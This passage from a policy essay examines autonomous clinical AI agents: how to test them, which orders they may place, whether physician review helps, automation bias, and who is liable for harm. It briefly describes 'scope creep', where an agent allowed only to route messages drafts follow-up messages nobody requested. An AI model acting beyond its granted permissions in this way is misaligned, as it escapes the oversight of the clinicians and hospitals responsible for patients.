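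This trial is a good model for the AMA's principle. The developer froze the software before the trial began, the clinics' ordinary staff operated it, and its results were compared with the best available measure of the disease rather than local physicians' opinions. The system still missed about one patient in eight, and the FDA authorized it that year. That was defensible because many people with diabetes skip eye exams, and a missed case has another chance of being caught at the next screening. But a blood-thinner agent that made a dangerous error in one order out of eight would be unacceptable.

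Other companies then won authorization for similar products, and insurers gained a billing code for them. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues published a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI exam during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Uptake has been slower than the evidence might suggest. Wu and colleagues studied US insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found that AI eye screening was one of only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims. Over 30 million people in the US have diabetes.

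The precedent is also narrow because IDx-DR screens for one disease and its only action is a referral. An agent that adjusts blood thinners, treats infections and manages blood pressure would need comparable evidence for each task.

### Why evidence expires

Trial results describe the version tested, and an AI product may contain several models that change separately. The tested release of Doctorina used one OpenAI model to play the doctor, another for final recommendations, a third for translation and follow-up, and a fourth for references. Most model names in its code included a date, which fixes the version. The name of the model playing the doctor had no date, so OpenAI could in principle have updated that model without any change to Doctorina's code.

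Replacing the model can greatly change how well an agent works. When Ferber and colleagues gave two other models the same tools and cases, the share of required tools that ran successfully fell from 87.5% with GPT-4 to 39.1% with Llama-3 and 7.8% with Mixtral. Both were weaker models, whereas a typical update is meant to be an improvement. Newer models have since replaced those in all the studies above and are very probably better at diagnosis. But a model that is better on average can still make new kinds of errors, so its predecessor's safety record doesn't show that it is safe.

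Patients change too. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alarms. Nobody had altered the software, but the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients enough to cause them.

Medical knowledge also changes. In 2019, American heart societies began recommending newer blood thinners over warfarin for most patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. An agent that performed perfectly in a 2018 trial by prescribing warfarin would have been out of date a year later.

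Starting over after every change would be impractical. A hospital with 200 orders a month would need 15 months to collect 3,000 cases, and the developer would probably have updated the agent several times by then. Matching the retesting to the change would be more realistic. A new screen layout might need only a quick check, while a new language model should have to repeat the simulated cases, run silently on current patients, and then handle a limited number of real orders under close review.

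### Monitoring and repeat audits

In June 2026, the AMA adopted specific triggers for repeat audits of the tools that health insurers use to review care. It wants a new audit whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially, and a comprehensive audit at least once a year regardless. These triggers cover model updates and new guidelines well. They would also suit clinical agents, since it would be odd to audit prescribing software less strictly than software that denies coverage for a drug.

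Under that policy, a change in the patients triggers nothing until the annual audit, which is too late for an agent that places orders every day. Liu and Liu's proposal handles this better by calling for each deployment to have an "autonomy safety case", which links the agent's authority to evidence from that setting and to the remaining risks. If the conditions it relies on no longer hold, the hospital withholds the action, reduces the agent's authority or suspends it. For instance, when laboratory results stop arriving, the blood-thinner agent could go back to drafting orders for a pharmacist to approve. Liu and Liu say their examples don't establish that delegated action is safe, and they call for independent evaluation of whether the scheme is workable and how burdensome it would be.

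Local evidence matters because a tool's results at one site often don't hold at another. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centers, reports that hospitals commonly deploy tools based on vendor accuracy figures that then don't hold up locally. It contrasts these with a sepsis alert at the Cleveland Clinic that identified 46% more cases than older tools across more than 760,000 patient encounters and cut false alerts tenfold. The guide credits careful local validation before deployment and sustained monitoring afterward.

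A single hospital may have too few cases to detect a rise in rare harms. If the blood-thinner agent's harm rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000 orders, a hospital with 200 orders a month would go from one injury every five months to one every two and a half, and could easily mistake the increase for chance. A hundred such hospitals pooling their data would see injuries rise from about 20 a month to 40. Individual hospitals can still track more frequent warning signs, such as how often pharmacists question a dose. They should also decide in advance what level of problems would lead them to suspend the agent, because suspending it will be harder once staff depend on it.

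### Whether physicians face a lower standard

Developers can fairly object that no physician has to meet this standard. A new internist may prescribe blood thinners before she has written 3,000 orders without causing harm, and she doesn't lose her license if her patients' blood tests drift out of range. Also, if an agent is better than the care patients now get, every year that trials delay its use leaves them with worse care.

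In an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, reported by the Advisory Board (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone will probably be better than physicians at cognitive medical tasks, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. Two of the four are a venture capitalist and the chief executive of a health technology company, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

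The objection understates the evidence that a new internist is competent. She has spent at least three years of residency treating patients under supervision, with more freedom as she showed she could handle it. Passing her exams is also stronger evidence of competence for her than for software, because a person who passes them almost certainly has many ordinary abilities that nobody tests. For example, few physicians would tell a patient that an operation done last year is still to come. Unlike an agent's mistakes, hers affect only her own patients.

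The objection is right about the comparison, however. An agent should have to show that its patients do at least about as well as similar patients under the clinicians who would otherwise treat them. It shouldn't have to show that it never harms anyone, because even correctly prescribed blood thinners sometimes cause bleeding. Where the alternative is no care at all, as it often was with eye screening, a lower standard makes sense. Hospitals would have to measure their clinicians' results to make this comparison, and many would find they don't have the figures.

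## Which tasks an agent may do and whether human supervision works

Even with good evidence about the blood-thinner agent, a hospital still has to decide how much to let it do. The hospital might let the agent adjust the dose of a stable patient but not start the drug in someone who bled last month. It also has to decide whether a physician should approve each order, and find out whether her approval would make the orders safer.

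### Setting permission by task and situation

A hospital deciding which tasks an agent may do can start with how severe the harm from an error could be. A missed vaccine reminder usually does little harm, while a doubled dose of a blood thinner can cause a brain hemorrhage. But a hospital that looked only at the worst possible outcome would permit almost nothing, because an error in almost any clinical function can seriously harm someone.

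It therefore matters whether someone can undo the error. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the software does and what it takes to undo that in practice. It doesn't depend on who authorized the action, so a physician's approval doesn't make a dangerous order easier to undo. An action can also become irreversible over time. A pharmacist can cancel the blood-thinner order until the patient swallows the pill, but after that an antidote may stop a bleed without repairing the damage.

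A reversible error still does harm if nobody notices it in time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only if the actions are readily reversible, there are too many to check individually, and the hospital can reliably spot unusual ones before they cause harm. The blood-thinner agent doesn't meet these conditions if the pharmacy fills orders within an hour and a pharmacist doesn't read the agent's log until the next morning. The hospital could meet them for non-urgent orders by holding each one until the pharmacist has read the log.

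Patients on a stable dose with a recent kidney test are much alike, but a patient with cancer and failing kidneys may be unlike anyone in the agent's trials. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds that automatically bring in a person, for example when a treatment is high-risk or its outcome irreversible. A hospital could add a threshold for unusual patients.

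Patients also differ in what they want. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two therapies have failed. The agent recommends palliative care because a third therapy would be toxic and extend survival only slightly. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle whether that recommendation is right.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development and clinical trials, turns such judgments into a score. It starts with a number for the agent's autonomy, then applies multipliers for reversibility, transparency and the potential effect on patients. The formula helps a hospital treat similar tasks alike, but a low multiplier can mask a serious risk. If each multiplier ran from 1 to 3, a potentially fatal action that was easy to reverse would score the same as a harmless one that nobody could reverse. A hospital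 should therefore also prohibit some actions outright, and *VITAL* calls for a written list of them.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sorts actions by type instead. Under its scheme, an agent may read records without approval and send low-risk prior authorization requests without a person checking each one. A clinician must sign off on drafted messages to patients and separately approve every clinical order and every change to the medication list. This default is sensible but coarse, because it requires the same approval for an overdue kidney test as for a blood thinner, which is much more dangerous to order.

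The hospital has to enforce its limits on the agent in software. The guide warns of "scope creep", in which an agent with permission to route messages decides that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message nobody requested. An agent without write access to the medication list can't change it, even if it infers that a change is needed. Many vendors request broad access at setup because that makes their product easier to connect, and the guide advises hospitals to negotiate narrower access.

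### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and notes that a later scale for self-driving cars has anchored regulation. In medicine the number of levels varies. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three, while *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses six, from no AI at all to AI that does everything. Four are enough to describe most decisions about permission:

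| Level | Example of a task | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Listing possible diagnoses before a visit | A physician makes the diagnosis |
| Acting after approval | Ordering a blood thinner | A physician approves each order before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Acting with later review | Ordering overdue kidney tests | A nurse reads the day's orders and cancels unnecessary ones |
| Acting alone | Screening for diabetic eye disease and referring patients | Nobody checks each result, but staff monitor the overall figures |

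Software that only suggests is an advisory tool, not an agent. Strictly speaking, only the second level has a human in the loop. People often call the third level human *on* the loop.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. A hospital can therefore install a better model without giving it more freedom, and can set different levels for different tasks. But the label "approver" could mislead, because an approver on this scale hears from the agent only in specified risky situations. A vendor could truthfully call a physician the approver of an agent whose routine orders she never sees.

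*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* concludes that no current system fully reaches its top level, where an agent runs a whole workflow, from checking the quality of an image to scheduling follow-up. Eye screening is fully autonomous only for one narrow task. In interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), participants described health agents as tightly restricted in practice. One said, "we don't like autonomy here". Another warned that if AI wrote histories straight into permanent records for enough patients, some of its mistakes would severely affect people's lives.

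### The argument against a human in the loop

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece published in JAMA in August 2026, directly challenged the AMA's view that physicians must stay central. Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health; and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

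They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose skill. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two working together, because people reject too many of its correct answers. Physicians who check AI's work to correct its errors would then probably make care worse.

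Their evidence on the five tasks is strong but mostly comes from simulations. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. They also cite a Microsoft system that solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access.

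A 2023 randomized trial is more relevant to agents, because the AI changed real patients' treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose clinicians made the adjustments. Insulin is unusually well suited to delegation to an AI, because patients measure their own blood sugar and can see the effect of a change within days.

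The JAMA paper bases its claim about human-AI pairs on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people did better than AI, working together improved on both, but when AI did better than people, adding a person made the results worse than AI alone. The paper also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The review is a reason to doubt that adding a physician helps, but it isn't evidence that doing so causes harm.

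They also draw an analogy with chess, in which a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board and an agreed definition of winning, while a medical agent has only the information someone has recorded, and patients may want different things.

### Studies of physicians working with AI

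*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, tabulates eight studies comparing physicians with AI. Only three of them also tested physicians using AI. In 2024 Goh and colleagues scored 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning on six cases. In 2025 Goh's group gave 92 physicians five written cases and scored their decisions about treatment and next steps. The same year, McDuff and colleagues had 20 internists list up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 published cases.

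| Study | Physicians without the AI | Physicians with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Physicians in each study scored higher with the AI than without it, though by only two points in 2024, and they never outscored the AI working alone. The 2025 management trial is the most favorable to the AMA's position, since physicians using GPT-4 practically matched GPT-4 alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) treats such findings as a challenge to the old assumption in medical informatics that people and computers do best together.

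These trials support the JAMA paper only indirectly. The physicians worked through each case with a chatbot available, and could ignore it or ask it the wrong question. A physician supervising an agent instead approves or rejects a finished decision. None of the three trials measured how often a physician in that role would block bad orders, or good ones by mistake. The trials also used tidy written summaries of cases rather than full patient records.

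These trials tested older AI models, however, and newer ones are harder for physicians to improve on. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning, while physicians scored 34%. The same researchers compared the model with physicians on 76 real emergency room cases. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 got the diagnosis exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% for the physicians. Narang (2026) quotes the researcher Adam Rodman as cautioning that this result doesn't mean deploying the model would make a difference to patients.

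### Automation bias and loss of skill

A person reviewing an agent's decisions can reject good ones or accept bad ones. Rejecting good decisions out of distrust is called algorithm aversion, and Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it. It is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Accepting bad decisions is often due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

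In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others scored 84.9%. All of them had taken a course on using AI, but it evidently wasn't enough to protect them from the errors.

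An earlier experiment measured both kinds of failure. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still chose the right category 46% of the time, and the least experienced only 20%. When the suggestion was right, even the most experienced chose a different category about 18% of the time. (Neighboring categories can be hard to tell apart, so many of those disagreements would have been minor.)

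Automation bias tends to increase as the agent improves. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations in a row without incident will check the next one less carefully. A physician who approves an order in under five seconds is technically in the loop, but she almost certainly hasn't compared it with the patient's record.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if using AI caused even part of it, physicians who supervise an agent for years may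 get worse at noticing its mistakes.

### The AMA's case and other replies

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room, and said that performing a diagnostic test isn't by itself practicing medicine.

Chest pain is an example that supports the AMA's position, because a patient may need an examination and a procedure within minutes, and the JAMA article accepts that robots can't yet do most procedures. The example is weaker support on the five cognitive tasks, where the dispute is about results. Many patients may prefer a physician, but that doesn't show that a physician improves an agent's choice of dose. The AMA's August statement avoids some of this difficulty by defining the physician's role by responsibilities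 rather than tasks.

Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, gives a more specific defense of human judgment in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. She recalls more than one case in a neurological intensive care unit when a patient's scans and scores showed no change, but she sensed that something was wrong and acted on it. She says the outcome would have been different each time if she had relied on the data. An agent reading the record would have missed whatever she noticed if nobody had recorded it. But people remember the hunches that turned out right, and a fair test would also count the times a clinician's instinct overruled a correct decision.

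Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily produce better care. He cites the trial in Kenya, where AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no measurable effect on treatment failure. That trial tested clinicians who had AI advice, though, so it isn't evidence against AI working alone. The JAMA article could cite it as another case where pairing clinicians with AI failed to help.

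The oncologist Vinay Prasad is largely sympathetic to the JAMA piece. He agrees that patients need human contact, but doubts it must always come from a board-certified oncologist, since an oncology nurse or a palliative care physician can often comfort a patient just as well. If so, the need for human contact is a reason to keep people involved in care, but it doesn't justify having a physician approve every order.

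### When review adds errors

A simple calculation shows when the JAMA authors would be right. Suppose an agent makes an error in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The final error rate includes the errors the reviewer misses and the errors she adds by overturning correct decisions. If the agent errs in 2% of cases and she catches 60% of those errors, 0.8% of cases remain wrong. If she also overturns 1% of the agent's correct decisions, she adds 0.98%, for a total of 1.78%, slightly better than the agent alone. If she overturns 2% of them, the total is 2.76%, and patients would be better off without her review.

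With this agent, she reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than about 1.2% of its correct decisions. The same reviewer can be valuable with a poor agent and harmful with a good one:

| Agent's error rate | After review, if she overturns 1% of correct decisions | After review, if she overturns 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 1.78% | 2.76% |
| 1% | 1.39% | 2.38% |

This fits Emanuel's argument, reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), that human oversight may lower performance as models become more accurate. Automation bias creates a different problem, since a reviewer who approves everything adds no errors but removes none either. The hospital pays for her time, and patients are still exposed to the agent's 2% error rate.

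The calculation counts all errors equally, so it understates the benefit of review if the errors the reviewer catches are worse than the ones she adds. Suppose one of the agent's errors does five times as much harm, on average, as one of hers. If she overturns 2% of correct decisions, her review then increases the number of errors but cuts total harm by about 40%. A physician who replaces a correct dose with another acceptable one, for example, may do no harm. The hospital therefore has to know what kinds of errors the agent and the reviewer make, as well as how many.

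### Designing the supervision

Hospitals can reduce errors by having the same reviewer check only the riskier orders. If the agent has a 2% error rate, 200 of every 10,000 orders are wrong. Suppose simple rules, such as flagging poor kidney function or a recent bleed, pick out 1,000 orders that include 140 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct decisions would correct 84 errors and introduce about 17. That leaves 133 errors, compared with 276 if she reviewed everything and 200 if she reviewed nothing.

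This works only if the flags are good. If the hospital chose the 1,000 orders at random, they would contain about 20 errors, and she would fix 12 and introduce about 20 new ones. Random checks are still useful for measuring how the agent performs, but they don't make its orders safer.

A second opinion on rejected orders would also help. If the reviewer looked at all 10,000 orders, she would want to overturn 316 and be wrong about 196 of them. Suppose a second physician examined those 316 and confirmed 90% of the justified rejections but only 30% of the mistaken ones. About 151 errors would remain, fewer than with no review. If another AI gave the second opinion instead, the combination would need its own test. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI as a teammate of clinicians, cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%,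 down from 77.4%.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends showing the reviewer the clinical reasoning behind a high-stakes order and giving her enough time to examine it. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 orders would take about 333 hours, while reviewing just the 1,000 flagged ones would take about 33. If a hospital requires approval of every order, reviewers are therefore likely to approve them quickly. A reviewer may add the most when she knows something the agent doesn't, for instance because she has just spoken to the patient.

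The guide also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent, because a rate near zero may mean that they approve everything automatically. But a higher rate doesn't prove that supervision is good. The reviewer who wants to overturn 316 orders has an override rate of about 3%, and most of her overrides are mistakes. To find that out, the hospital would need independent specialists to judge a sample of her overrides. It could also measure how many errors she catches by adding test orders with known mistakes to her queue, as long as the software stops those orders from reaching a pharmacy.

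Physicians can stay central without approving every action. They can decide which patients the agent may treat, choose which cases need review, and lower its autonomy when results get worse. If an agent is better than physicians at a task, this kind of supervision is easier to defend than requiring them to approve every action. If the agent is worse, or nobody has compared them, the hospital has good reason to keep requiring approval for actions that could do serious harm.

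Someone also has to be able to take over when the agent stops. The guide advises hospitals to rehearse a shutdown, partly because the backup plan may depend on staff who aren't there at night or on weekends. The Polish results suggest also having physicians regularly choose some doses without first seeing the agent's answer.

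## Who is liable when an agent harms a patient

If supervision fails and the blood-thinner agent injures a patient, she has to sue a clinician, a hospital or a developer, because software has no legal standing and no money. American courts apply different rules to each type of defendant. Most of those rules are state law, so the same injury can lead to different results in different states.

### Clinicians and the standard of care

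A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused an injury that money can compensate. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove malpractice. Other clinicians usually testify about what the standard required.

Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a 2019 JAMA article in which the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues examined when a physician who gets advice from an AI could be liable. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard or unusual care, whether its advice is right, and whether the physician follows it. She is likely to be liable in only two, when the AI correctly recommends standard care and she rejects the advice, and when it wrongly recommends unusual care and she follows it. In the other six, either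 the patient does well or the physician gave standard care. The legally safest course for her is therefore to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, even if its unusual suggestions are sometimes better for patients.

With an agent, she may not decide on the individual order herself. A court would have to judge her supervision instead, for example whether she let the agent treat unsuitable patients or ignored signs that it was making mistakes. Expert witnesses would have little established practice to compare her with. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include AI, in which case a physician could be negligent for not using it.

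Besides malpractice, physicians face legal risk under a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The rule, finalized in 2024, requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it. A physician in a small practice has few ways to test whether an agent underdoses one ethnic group, so the physician's legal risk depends largely on how much effort counts as reasonable.

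### Hospitals

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American physicians are independent contractors. A hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence, but courts in many states make an exception if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for the hospital.

Under this rule, replacing a nurse with an agent could make an injured patient's case harder to win. If a nurse misreads a kidney test and the patient is injured, the hospital pays. If software makes the same mistake, no employee has been negligent in reading the test, so the patient must find someone who was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the software.

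An injured patient could try to show that the hospital itself was negligent. In many states, hospitals have their own duties to patients. Pennsylvania's supreme court listed four in 1991: to maintain safe equipment, to select competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practices medicine on the premises, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. A hospital that bought an agent without testing it, or kept using it after pharmacists complained, would be vulnerable to a claim under at least the first and last duties. Courts generally don't treat hospitals as sellers of the products they use in treatment, so the patient would still have to prove negligence.

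### Developers

Someone injured by a defective product can sue its manufacturer. The defect can be an error in making a particular item, a dangerous design, or an inadequate warning. Many states hold manufacturers strictly liable for at least some defects, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

A dispute over an agent would usually be about its design, and in many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. For example, it could be enough to show that the developer should have added a simple rule to block any order for a drug when kidney function is below a set level. The patient might not have to explain why the language model misread a test result.

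But courts disagree about whether software is a product. The traditional definition covers physical goods, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants awaiting trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. An agent that sends an order to a pharmacy does more than express an idea, so the Florida approach would favor an injured patient. If a court rejects that approach, the patient can still sue the developer for negligence, which is harder to prove.

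A developer could also argue that it warned the physician. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many devices meet their duty to warn by informing the physician, who is supposed to weigh the risk for each patient. The doctrine makes little sense when an agent orders a drug before any physician has considered the patient.

FDA authorization can also affect whether a patient can sue an agent's developer. In 2008 the US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks most state claims over the design and warnings of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by shorter routes, which generally don't give developers this protection. If agents someday go through premarket approval, as patients might want, their developers could become harder to sue.

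### Contracts that shift the loss

The hospital's contract with the developer may matter more than any of these doctrines. Software companies commonly disclaim warranties, cap their liability at a multiple of the fees, and require the buyer to check the output. Some also require indemnification, meaning the buyer reimburses the developer for claims by third parties, including patients.

A patient who never signed the contract can generally still sue the developer. The contract determines who bears the cost afterward. A hospital that pays $2 million to a patient may be able to recover only a year's fees from the developer whose model caused the injury. A large hospital can negotiate better terms, but a two-physician practice usually has to accept the standard ones, and so may end up insuring a much richer company against that company's own mistakes. (Some courts refuse to enforce such a promise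 unless the wording is very clear.)

### Court cases so far

Courts have decided few cases about injuries from clinical AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed the case law for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023 and involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Other developers will want the same defense, which is plausible for a tool that only advises but much weaker for an agent that acts before a doctor decides. A developer might try to keep the defense by contractually requiring a physician to approve every order, even if it sells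 the agent as a way to save physicians that work.

In a 2022 case about ordinary software, a patient's family sued Cerner, a supplier of electronic health records. They alleged that a physician ordered continuous oxygen monitoring after an operation, but the software scheduled it to start the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but a federal appeals court revived the case because a jury could reasonably find the design defective. If developers can face trial over software that changes the timing of a physician's order, they should also face that risk over an agent that writes the order itself.

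Patients have also sued insurers. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let families continue with part of a suit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to end coverage of nursing care. The surviving claims were mainly for breach of the insurance contract, so the ruling offers little guidance on malpractice.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. For clinical AI, his claim is more a prediction than a description of current rulings, because the developer in the Alabama case won. Hilbert also said these cases will be difficult, partly because fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model and some harm appears only after deployment.

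### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them based on what they think a jury would do. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged the physician more favorably if she accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead did not protect her in the same way. The analysis by Price and colleagues, by contrast, treats standard care as a legally safe choice whatever the AI recommends.

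In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the share without AI. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern.

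In both experiments, the physician made the decision and the AI only advised. But if jurors react the same way to agents, they would judge a physician more harshly for wrongly blocking an order than for wrongly approving one, because they would see from the agent's log that she overruled a correct order. This would give her another reason, on top of automation bias, to approve orders without much thought.

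Hospitals could reduce that pressure by recording how often the agent is wrong. When Bernstein's team told participants that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. The drop was much smaller in the lung cancer case.

### The AMA's liability framework

The AMA published its liability framework as an issue brief on October 29, 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology's development and deployment is beyond physicians' control. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI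 harms patients* that the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

Muoio reports that the framework covers AI's actions, so it applies to agents as well as advisory tools. The AMA's existing policies suggest that developers would be responsible for whether the model works and for disclosing where it doesn't. Hospitals would be responsible for using it in suitable conditions with adequate safeguards, and physicians for their own clinical judgment.

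That division is reasonable, but one person can have more than one of these roles. According to an earlier AMA brief on state legislation, physicians can be developers, deployers or end users. A physician who owns her practice and installs a prescribing agent in it is its deployer. Under the AMA's division, she should be responsible for how she set it up, so the framework offers her less protection than it offers a physician whose hospital chose the agent.

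According to Bettelheim, the AMA called in November for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA repeated its older position that an organization should be responsible if it makes physicians use a product that then causes harm, and applied it to insurers and technology vendors as well as hospitals.

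The AMA gives the example of a system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what information the system used. In such cases, the AMA wants the patient to recover damages from the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, rather than through a malpractice claim against the physician.

The October brief covers legal liability, while the AMA's broader report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, covers physicians' accountability. A physician can be accountable for a patient in the report's sense, by explaining what went wrong and arranging further treatment, without owing the patient money.

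The AMA still wants to limit physicians' liability for AI, but it has changed how it proposes to do so. In its 2023 principles, it wanted this liability to be limited and to follow existing approaches to malpractice. In its response to the federal government's 2025 plan for AI, it asked for liability to be apportioned appropriately and for limits on what physicians owe for AI's errors. By November 2026, it wanted new statutes. Existing law may have looked safer to the AMA in 2023, when most clinical AI gave advice and physicians could protect themselves by giving standard care.

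### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman takes dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Her hospital uses an agent to renew prescriptions. Her latest blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and the US label recommends half her usual dose at her level of kidney function. The agent renews the old dose. Three weeks later, a brain bleed leaves her permanently disabled.

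She first has to show that the excess dose caused the bleed. The defendants will reply that she was old, that her kidney disease itself raised the risk, and that some patients bleed on the right dose. In most states she needs to prove only that the overdose more likely than not caused it.

If the developer's model misread the result, perhaps by mistaking last year's normal test for the current one, the patient would argue that the agent was defectively designed, since a fixed rule could have compared the dates and blocked the renewal. The hospital would be at fault too if it had skipped its own testing or used the agent on patients for whom the developer had not validated it. A physician who had followed the instructions and seen no sign of trouble would probably not be negligent. The AMA would also hold the developer liable. If the model had read the record correctly but the hospital's laboratory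 system had failed to send the new result, the hospital would be the more obvious defendant.

Suppose the hospital's record system had an alert that would have stopped the order, but the hospital had switched it off. Hospitals have good reasons to disable alerts, because clinicians who see too many start to ignore them all. Those reasons don't apply to an agent, so the hospital would have to explain why it didn't keep this alert on for the agent's orders. The developer might also be liable if it knew that hospitals often disable alerts, because it could have designed the agent to stop renewing such drugs whenever the alert was off.

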